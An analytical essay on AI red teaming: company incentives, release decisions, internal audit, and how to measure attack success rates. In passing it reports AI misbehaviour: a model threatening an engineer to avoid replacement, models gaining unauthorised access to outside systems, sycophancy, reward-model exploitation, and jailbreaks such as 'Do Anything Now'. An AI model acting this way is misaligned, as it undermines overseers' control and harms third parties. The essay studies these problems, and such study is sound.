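Fear of scandal can make up for a company's low share of the harm, but only if the tests that prevent scandals also prevent the harm. If the company had to choose between the two, it would gain $50 million from a week spent on the scandal and $5 million from a week spent on the harm to strangers.

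In practice, nobody can reliably tell a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe from a 1.5 per cent chance, and this uncertainty lets optimistic managers assume that the extra week of testing would find nothing. Managers may also pay for tests that lose money because they care about strangers' welfare for its own sake. Anthropic claims that this need not be a sacrifice in the long run. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote its belief that "the market will reward" trustworthy AI. But in the same filing, Anthropic describes the returns on its safety spending as unclear and the work as "resource-intensive". It also links its revenue to new models and says that staying at the frontier inherently involves continuous releases.

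Anthropic did not disclose its safety budget in the filing. Earlier that month, it had said that safety work used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure cannot show whether the company tests too little, because it omits salaries and outside testers, and nobody knows what the right share would be.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI and resigned around the start of October 2026, described similar pressure from the inside. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary. He blamed a culture of optimism about solving problems as they arise, which is compatible with sincere concern for safety. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson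 had thought about publicity too. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he had hired a public relations firm, though he maintained that the decision to speak out was his alone. He also argued that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, as we would expect from the example.

### What "security theater" meant

Security theater means precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) applied the phrase to AI red teaming after a review of six exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models in the DEF CON competition. The researchers also read the comments on red teaming that companies, academics and campaigners had sent to NIST, the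 US standards agency.

They found that red-teaming exercises differed in four ways. The exercises had different purposes, which were often vague. They tested different things, from a bare model to one with safeguards. The people, time and methods also varied. Experts in two cases worked for six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task. Some of the testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Finally, the exercises led to different results, including how much the company published and what it fixed.

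All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. This does not prove that the companies ignored their red teams, since fixing the problems may have been enough, but the published reports often gave too little detail for the researchers to tell. The researchers also saw a conflict of interest in using employees, who may never recommend blocking a release. Outsiders might recommend it more readily, but they often have no power to enforce it.

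The study's criticism is narrower than its subtitle, *Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, might suggest. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and found that in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected to vague appeals to red teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk", which they said "verge on security theater", and especially to its use as a "catch-all response to quiet all regulatory concerns about model safety". They also warned that it could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company reports that it did red teaming without revealing what it found or fixed.

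The evidence supports that charge but not a broader one. The researchers found their six cases by searching for public reports and knew that companies might do more in private. So they could judge what companies told the public much better than how well the teams worked. The newest cases also date from 2023, before Anthropic told its Frontier Red Team to publicise its findings.

### Marketing, regulatory capture and the case for publicity

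Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, has accused Amodei of regulatory capture, that is, of frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would help Anthropic and hurt its rivals. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the same accusation after a speech in which Clark compared AI models to mysterious and sometimes scary creatures. Neither accuser is neutral. Nvidia and Anthropic had clashed over limits on selling chips to China, and Sacks is a prominent investor who opposes Anthropic's views on regulation.

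Anthropic's defenders can point out that its position has hurt it politically. Kahn reports that White House officials were displeased when the company endorsed a California law requiring developers of powerful models to disclose how they try to prevent catastrophes. Amodei was also absent from a White House dinner for technology leaders in September 2025. This makes it less likely that the company's position is simply marketing, but it does not refute the charge of regulatory capture, because a company might accept short-term political harm in return for rules that favour it in the long term.

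The dispute is about the rules Anthropic wants. An accurate red-team finding can still help a self-interested campaign. To show regulatory capture, a critic would have to show that a proposed rule would cost Anthropic less than its competitors without making the public correspondingly safer, and no red-team result can establish whether that is true.

Others doubt the findings themselves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2025 that catastrophic risks were overblown and that models were "dumber than a cat". That position has become much harder to defend, at least for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

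The best argument for publicity is that other people need the information. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, told Goldman before the launch of Claude Opus 4 that the company shared its safety standards to put pressure on other developers (*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, 2025). He called this a "race to the top". Anthropic then published a 120-page system card for the model. The card describes a fictional scenario in which Claude learned that the engineer planning to replace it was having an affair, and frequently threatened to expose him.

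The headlines were alarming, and some people on social media concluded that they could trust neither Claude Opus 4 nor its maker. Goldman worried that other companies would see this reaction and disclose less. She noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. But both events came before the backlash, so it can't have caused them, and developers must already have had reasons to publish little.

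Some evidence suggests that publicity pushes companies to act. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by searching its own records, found its three incidents, and published them on 30 July with a request that other developers do the same. Feffer and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data and told OpenAI. The company made the attack harder only after the researchers published it 90 days later. The timing does not prove that publication caused the fix, but most of the other weaknesses in the papers Feffer and colleagues reviewed had no known fix.

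### Signs that tell the purposes apart

Outsiders cannot observe motives, but some actions would make little sense for a company that cared only about its image. The clearest example is a costly delay. Anthropic's delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are possible examples. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei's own list of such actions includes the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model, unusually aggressive filtering of biological content and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a great deal, but Amodei himself pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. A delay may prevent a scandal as well as a disaster, so it is the strongest evidence of concern for security when the company would probably have escaped blame for the harm.

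Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic whose own list included the 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing severe risks. In that version, the company dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show the risks were under control. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". This matters for Lin's test because Anthropic has sometimes put safety ahead of sales, but has also withdrawn a promise to do so in the hardest cases. Its public position is that any slowdown must be shared. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay on pacing the frontier.

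Unflattering publications are another sign that a red team serves security rather than reputation. A company that feared only embarrassment would not have announced that its models had broken into three organisations, but one seeking influence might have, because an alarming report can make the model look powerful and the company look candid. Reports of a company's own mistakes are therefore better evidence than reports of what its models can do. Anthropic's July report contained both, but it came after OpenAI's disclosure had made silence riskier, and the affected organisations might have revealed the break-ins themselves.

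Whether a red team tests for harms that would never make headlines is the most useful sign of its purpose, and the hardest to see. A chatbot might give slightly worse medical advice in a language that few journalists read, or make fraud a little cheaper for a criminal whom nobody ever connects to the model. Preventing such harms does almost nothing for a company's image. A list of the tests the company ran, or of those it decided against, would show whether it tried. Feffer and colleagues ask companies to disclose the significant risks that their red teams knowingly left unexamined and the cost of each exercise, which none of their six cases reported in full. With both, a reader could compare what a company spends on avoiding offensive answers with what it spends on harms that nobody would trace back to it.

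## What happens to a red team's findings

A finding makes a product safer only if someone outside the red team acts on it. Suppose a tester gets a new model to correct a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. The tester records the prompts and answers, and staff rate how severe the finding is. Engineers then try to fix the problem, perhaps with a filter that blocks such conversations. The red team attacks again to see whether the fix works, and managers decide whether to release the model with the risk that remains.

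People can disagree about that last step even when they accept the same numbers. If a fix reduces the attack's success rate across 1,000 variations from 30 per cent to 2 per cent, the engineers may consider the problem solved, while the tester may reply that a patient criminal will keep trying. A numerical limit on the success rate, agreed in advance, would settle the argument. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the policies that 12 AI companies had published for managing catastrophic risks, found that no company had set such a limit for attacks on its safeguards. Few of the companies firmly committed to letting outsiders repeat the tests of those safeguards.

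### Who can accept the remaining risk

Most of the frameworks leave this decision to executives. At OpenAI, staff give the Safety Advisory Group one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice or decide without it. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it.

Stelling and colleagues scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Under that version, similar reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included approving training and release decisions. The two executives shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before release.

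Amazon's testers report any model that crosses a critical threshold to the head of security, a lawyer and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed it. The senior vice-president has an obvious interest in releasing the model. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee.

None of these procedures gives the red team a veto, with good reason, since people who are good at finding flaws aren't necessarily good at weighing them against the benefits of a release. But an advisory red team depends on executives receiving its reports intact and listening to them. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes that managers may correct factual errors in a red team's report but may not "delete, soften, or rewrite findings", and that the findings go directly to a board committee. Janssen, a consultant,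 wrote this for red teams that test business strategies, and nobody has tried it yet, but it would suit AI red teams just as well.

Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments to the most important actions, including pausing development. An employee reading such a framework could learn who meets to make the decision and which reports they read, but not what finding would stop the release.

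### "The last pass"

The interviews for *Organization Matters* give a rare view of how managers receive findings. Three researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, recruiting them through social networks and referrals from participants. The first two interviews helped shape the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Of those 15 participants, six handled AI risks inside technology companies, five were university researchers, and four worked for specialist red-teaming firms or on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

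Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. The researchers say this treats red teaming as "the last pass". By that stage, a serious finding can force the company to redo expensive work and miss its launch date, so the people responsible for the product have a reason to resist the finding.

One participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another participant, testing weather-prediction software, found a way to pause the sensors connected to the AI system. His team also generated fake reports of weather disasters, which managers at first thought might make good social media promotion. Once the managers understood what the attacks implied, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's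 basic design, and the defenders could not fix it.

Red teams were also often junior and outnumbered. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A university researcher said familiarity was also a problem, because testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where those colleagues have already built defences.

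Some companies tested for little beyond what a regulator would check. A risk specialist wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list from government agencies and internet-monitoring firms. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team watched for a different set of keywords, and their meetings covered only those words. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be "the second least compliant" on AI safety. She expected regulators to punish only the worst offender, and thought being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

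Even a thorough keyword test can miss harms that are not on its list. For example, a chatbot could give a patient dangerous advice without using a forbidden word. Some teams did more than the minimum. One team testing an AI therapy product arranged for human counsellors to support test users who showed signs of distress.

Seventeen interviews can show that these pressures exist but not how common they are. Chinese content rules also explain much of the reliance on keyword lists, so that finding may not apply elsewhere. Late testing is less specific to China. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says that the company runs its suite of safety evaluations once a model is fully trained. Microsoft organised the work differently for Phi-3, attacking and repairing the model in repeated rounds.

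### Release decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

In February 2025, shortly before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a controlled trial suggested that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which relays an investigation by TIME, describes how five members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, who were at a conference in California, spent hours going over the results in a hotel room. They still could not tell whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held it back for ten days.

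Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out what the red team should look for. At AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2, a model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be unreliable or no more detailed than what a search engine could find. At ASL-3, a model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon. A model at ASL-3 needed stronger safeguards. Until those were ready, Anthropic would have to weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it.

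According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the team offered to work through the night to finish the extra tests in 72 hours and keep to the schedule. Amodei told them they would not do a good job at that speed and should take longer. After almost a week of work with outside biosecurity experts, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

Amodei called the delay "painful", and he approved it while closing an investment round worth billions of dollars. The process worked, but it depended heavily on him. The testers had offered to protect the release date, and a different chief executive might have accepted. It is also unclear what Anthropic would have done if the further tests had confirmed the danger.

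Claude Opus 4 provided a partial answer three months later. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that, in internal tests, the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached ASL-3, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. The finding changed the conditions of the release but did not prevent it.

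OpenAI received a much vaguer warning in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions measured it. The standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI trusted these results over its testers and launched the update on 25 April.

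The new version praised almost anything that users told it, which could be dangerous for people with a mental illness. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes an OpenAI employee who had boasted shortly before the withdrawal that this was "the quickest we've shipped an update" to the main GPT-4o line. In its post-mortem, OpenAI admitted that approving the launch was the wrong decision, but did not name the people who approved it. OpenAI also promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking future launches, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

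Anthropic had decided in advance that a model's help with biological weapons could stop its release, and it had a trial that measured such help. OpenAI had no comparable rule or measurement for flattery, so its testers had only their impressions to set against favourable statistics just before launch.

Testers also need time to confirm what they suspect. Schuett (2023) notes in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had since cut its safety testing from months to days. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities had been discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

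That reply is reasonable for tests that a computer can run overnight, but less convincing for work by experts who explore a model without knowing what they will find. No one has traced any particular harm to the shorter tests, but that is weak reassurance, because we don't know what testers would have found in the missing weeks.

OpenAI acted more cautiously with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Such a model might, for example, break into a computer system that its user never asked it to touch. OpenAI shelved the public release it had planned for October, a decision that its framework leaves to the company's leaders.

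Of these cases, GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a finding stopping a release. But OpenAI had disclosed only two months earlier that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Another attack by a newly released model would have badly damaged the company, so it had strong selfish reasons to act on the finding. Its decision is evidence that red-team findings can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that they would do so without a recent incident.

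### Changing the criteria

A threshold binds a company only until the company changes or drops it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that this process was defined and rigorous, and denied that the company could change the policy whenever it liked, but no one outside the company had a vote.

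Anthropic had already dropped one promise in this way. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, the next level of danger, by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching ASL-4. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, its policy contained general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. The spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document on its website but left it out of its main list of revisions.

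Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, went further and dropped the commitment to slow down or stop regardless of what competitors do. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) quotes a spokeswoman's explanation to TIME that policymakers had turned towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth", while federal discussions about safety had made little progress. She denied that the change was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military and surveillance uses of Claude. TBPN Digest interprets the new version as allowing Anthropic to release a model that it considers dangerous if a competitor has already released one that is about as risky.

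The reasoning is that if criminals can already use a rival's model, withholding an equally dangerous one hinders them little, while Anthropic loses customers and influence. Anthropic's previous policy contained a milder version of this argument. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had gone ahead without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

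Stelling and colleagues object that standards could then fall across the industry. One company releases a risky model, perhaps because its tests missed the danger. A second company finds the same danger in its own model but releases it anyway because the first company did, and a third cites both to justify its own release. Each company judges that it has added only a little risk, but nobody has decided that the total is acceptable.

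The change means that the same red-team finding can have different consequences. If a red team had shown in January 2026 that a model without adequate safeguards gave novices serious help with a weapon, Anthropic might have had to hold the model back. By March, whether it had to do so depended partly on what its competitors had released.

In exchange, Anthropic discloses more, through a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports. For one risk report, it had Claude write a review and then published the criticisms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the review's criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also disclosed that senior people had argued for and against a decision to raise the risk level. Companies rarely reveal that such a decision was close. But Anthropic trained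 the reviewer. It had also redacted an entire incident that the review rated among the most informative about the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

### Internal audit and the board

A board that wants to know whether managers handled a finding properly usually has to ask those managers. As Schuett points out, many directors work part-time and depend on what senior management tells them. A head of research whose career would benefit from a launch may play down its risks.

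Internal audit is a permanent team inside the company that checks how well the company manages risk. It reports directly to the board and is meant to give the board its own source of information. Its head, the chief audit executive, keeps senior management informed, but management may not interfere with the work. The team checks whether the people responsible for risk, including the red team and the executives who receive its findings, are doing what they should, and it does not have to attack models itself.

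Schuett suggests that two or more auditors might spend two to four weeks on each review. For a recent launch, they could check whether every finding the red team rated severe was fixed and retested, and whether executives saw the unresolved findings before approving the release. Auditors can also repeat a risk calculation, hire an outside red team, or ask an engineer to break a safety rule and see whether anyone notices. An employee who fears dismissal for opposing a launch could speak to the auditors in confidence.

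A company has to choose what its auditors will examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. An audit of the model might check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect its real behaviour. That requires scarce specialists, and the results go out of date as attackers find new methods. A governance audit examines who can approve a release, who can overrule a warning and how bad news reaches the board. It costs less, its results last longer, and it comes closest to showing what happened to a finding. However, a company that followed its procedures perfectly could get full marks even if its test was poor.

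The company must also decide who does the auditing. Its own employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive, employed by the company, bring in outside specialists. Auditors who see code and computer logs can check more than those who see only policies and organisation charts, but wider access creates more opportunities for theft. Companies can reduce this risk with secure rooms and time limits.

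It is also hard to decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audited once a year could release three between audits. More frequent audits would catch problems sooner but take more of developers' and safety teams' time.

The case for internal audit at AI companies rests mainly on analogy with other industries, where studies link it to better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls. Schuett found no studies that measured its effect in AI companies. Internal audit also needs capable auditors who are willing to report bad news, and a board that will act on it. Even so, 86 per cent of the 51 experts in a survey Schuett cites agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should have an internal audit team. In 2023, Schuett found no public evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had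 one. Two years later, Gomez and colleagues found plenty of outside tests and security certificates, but little evidence that anyone checked whether the companies complied with their own safety frameworks.

The scores in Stelling and colleagues' study suggest a similar gap. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The table gives results for seven of the 12 companies on three kinds of oversight. G42 is a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates.

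| Company | Risk oversight by a board committee | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 90% |

These scores measure what companies promised in one kind of document in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. A company may do more or less than it has written down. Meta's proxy statement, a filing for shareholders, mentions an internal audit team, according to Schuett, but the company's AI safety framework gives that team no role.

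The scores also show that better governance is achievable. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every point of governance would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. Banks and airlines have had internal auditors for years, so AI companies would not have to create the role from scratch.

Even the companies with high scores in the table have gaps in their oversight. OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, but the company's framework provides no internal auditors to tell the board when it should. Anthropic's policy promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that staff had written the required report on a dangerous model and sent it to the right people, without checking whether its conclusion was correct.

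## How a red team's performance can be measured

Suppose a red team reports three serious flaws in a new model. The team found 60 per cent of the serious flaws if the model has five, but only 5 per cent if it has 60. The board would see the same report in either case. A report with no findings could mean either that the model is safe or that the team is weak.

To judge the red team, the board needs to know more than the number of findings. It could ask how many attacks the team tried, what another team found in the same model, or whether the red team found flaws that somebody had planted.

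### Attack success rates

Researchers often summarise a red-teaming exercise with an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated procedure. Either rate is valid, but the two can differ widely for the same exercise. Suppose a tester sends each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, and every attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of working. About 50 of the 5,000 attempts will succeed, so the rate per attempt is about 1 per cent. But the chance that a given request works at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, so the tester will achieve about 32 of the 50 goals, and the rate per goal is about 63 per cent.

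The attack success rate per attempt is more relevant if the company bans attackers after a few tries, and the rate per goal is more relevant if they can keep trying. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Even at that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 1,400 attempts, if attempts were independent.

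Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid. One study they re-examined compared two ways of attacking Meta's Llama 2 model. Adding a specially computed string of characters to each request succeeded 31 per cent of the time, while varying the settings that control how the model picks its words succeeded 89 per cent of the time. However, the study's researchers judged only one answer per request for the character strings. For the settings, they generated 392 answers per request and judged the one that a scoring program rated most harmful. With 392 independent tries, even an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once.

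Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2 without using any attack technique. They sent each request 50 times, with the randomness of the model's answers set high, and counted at least one success for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaking techniques had reached 88 per cent on the same model with about as many tries, though a different judge decided what counted as a success. Much of the success of some apparently sophisticated attacks may therefore come from repetition.

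The earlier study's requests were also a problem. They were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A model that helped with the other nine could get a bad safety score without doing anything clearly wrong.

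Measuring an attack success rate also requires judging which answers are harmful, and in large tests the judge is often another AI model. Its mistakes can make two equally safe models look different. For example, models A and B might each give harmful answers to half of the attacks. If the judge catches 76 per cent of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless ones, it will report an attack success rate of 46 per cent. If it catches 90 per cent of B's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its harmless ones, it will report 60 per cent. The reported rates differ even though the judge is right 80 per cent of the time for both models.

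*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, applied eight ways of judging harm to the same answers. The choice of judge, and of the cut-off for calling an answer harmful, changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment used only two models, two attacks and one set of English prompts, so it can't show how often rankings change. The review also found that papers often take their criteria for success from earlier work without stating them.

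Even when successes are judged well, a success rate doesn't measure how severe each one was. If each result is scored only as pass or fail, a model that swore at ten users would look worse than one that gave a single user a working recipe for nerve gas. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks it examined scored safety this way, ignoring severity.

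### What a clean result proves

If a red team makes *n* independent attempts and every one fails, the true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which is called the 95 per cent upper bound. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

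A perfect score can prove little, as a well-known audit shows. Holistic AI, a London company that sells software for auditing AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet soon after its release in February 2025 and reported that it had resisted 100 per cent of jailbreaking attempts. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025) reported this result, along with the auditor's claim that the model's "flawless adversarial resistance sets the benchmark for AI security".

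The audit used 37 jailbreaking prompts, which puts the upper bound on the rate of successful attacks at about 8 per cent, or roughly one in twelve. A model that failed against 2 per cent of such attacks would still have had a 47 per cent chance of a perfect score. The test also could not distinguish between the best models. OpenAI's o1 blocked all 37 prompts too, and Holistic AI's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* shows GPT-4.5 blocking 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

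Holistic AI also reported safe answers to all 237 of its prompts, which appear to include the 37 jailbreaks. For 237 attempts the bound is about 1.3 per cent. But the company does not describe the other 200 prompts, and if they were ordinary requests without any trick, they are weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. The audit was better at identifying weak models. DeepSeek R1 blocked only 12 of the 37 jailbreaks and Grok-3 only one, and those gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

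Even the 8 per cent bound depends on future attacks resembling the ones in the test. Holistic AI used known exploits, such as "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to play a character without rules. A developer can train a model to refuse a famous prompt, and a real attacker whose prompt fails will try something else. Many of the 37 prompts may also have been variations on a few tricks. A model that has learned to refuse a trick will probably refuse other versions of it, so ten versions of one trick provide much less evidence than ten different tricks.

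Lakera's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet Risk Report* was less favorable to the same model, giving it a risk score of 31.54 on a scale from 0 (it resisted every attack) to 100 (it always gave in). The model still ranked second of 14. Lakera and Holistic AI used different attacks, so neither result refutes the other. Both companies sell AI security products.

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much more often attacks succeed when attackers adapt them to a model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes its prompt injection tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet working as an agent. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. After red teamers developed new attacks for this model, the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

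The institute also repeated its attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had been independent with the same 57 per cent chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some of the attacker's goals must have been much harder to achieve than others. An average over many goals can therefore exaggerate how likely repeated attacks are to achieve the hard ones, and it hides how easily the others can be achieved.

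Attackers can also adapt within a single conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with attacks spread over several messages, and no model resisted every attack. The lowest attack success rate was 7.89 per cent, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two red teams can estimate how many flaws they have both missed if they attack the same model separately and then compare lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch and count the marked ones.

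Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and a second finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the flaws in the model, the total is 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100. The usual formula gives the same total by multiplying the two teams' findings and dividing by the overlap: 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, so about 42 remain unknown.

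The estimate is rough. With an overlap of only 12, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 65 to 130. The estimate also depends on the teams testing the same version of the model, working without sharing ideas and agreeing on when two findings are the same flaw. The formula doesn't work if one team counts the same jailbreak in French and German as two flaws and the other counts it as one.

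The assumption most likely to fail is that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. Some flaws are easier to find than others, and testers who read the same research will try the same attacks. Suppose 30 of the 100 flaws are easy, and both teams find most of those and few of the rest, so the overlap rises from 12 to 24. The formula now gives a total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 flaws. The teams know of 46 and conclude that only four remain, when there are 54.

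When both teams favour the same easy flaws, the estimate of the total number of flaws is too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. A company would do better to treat that estimate as a minimum. If the teams specialise in different areas, the estimate is too high. A team of virologists and a team of hackers, for example, might have almost no findings in common, and the formula would then give a total that is far too high.

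Anthropic already has two groups of testers whose findings it could compare in this way. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, about three months early, with an automated red-teaming system. The company compared the system with bounties, open to hundreds of people, that tested its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the system beat the human participants in all but one test and found weaknesses within 48 hours.

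Anthropic wanted its internal findings to be "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. The internal system could meet that standard and still miss dangerous jailbreaks that bounty participants had found. Counting the jailbreaks that both found would be more useful, because that number would help estimate how many neither had found.

### Planting a flaw

A more direct way to test a red team is to plant known flaws in the model and count how many the team finds. If a company plants 20 flaws and the team finds 15, its detection rate is 75 per cent. If the team also finds 30 flaws that nobody planted, and those are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the model probably had 40 unplanted flaws to begin with (30 ÷ 0.75).

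Anthropic tried this with a single, subtle flaw. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal. Developers often train models using automated graders, called reward models, that score their answers. The researchers gave their model invented documents describing biases in these graders, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned to give whatever answers it predicted the graders would score highly, even when users would not want them. It also exploited biases that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit.

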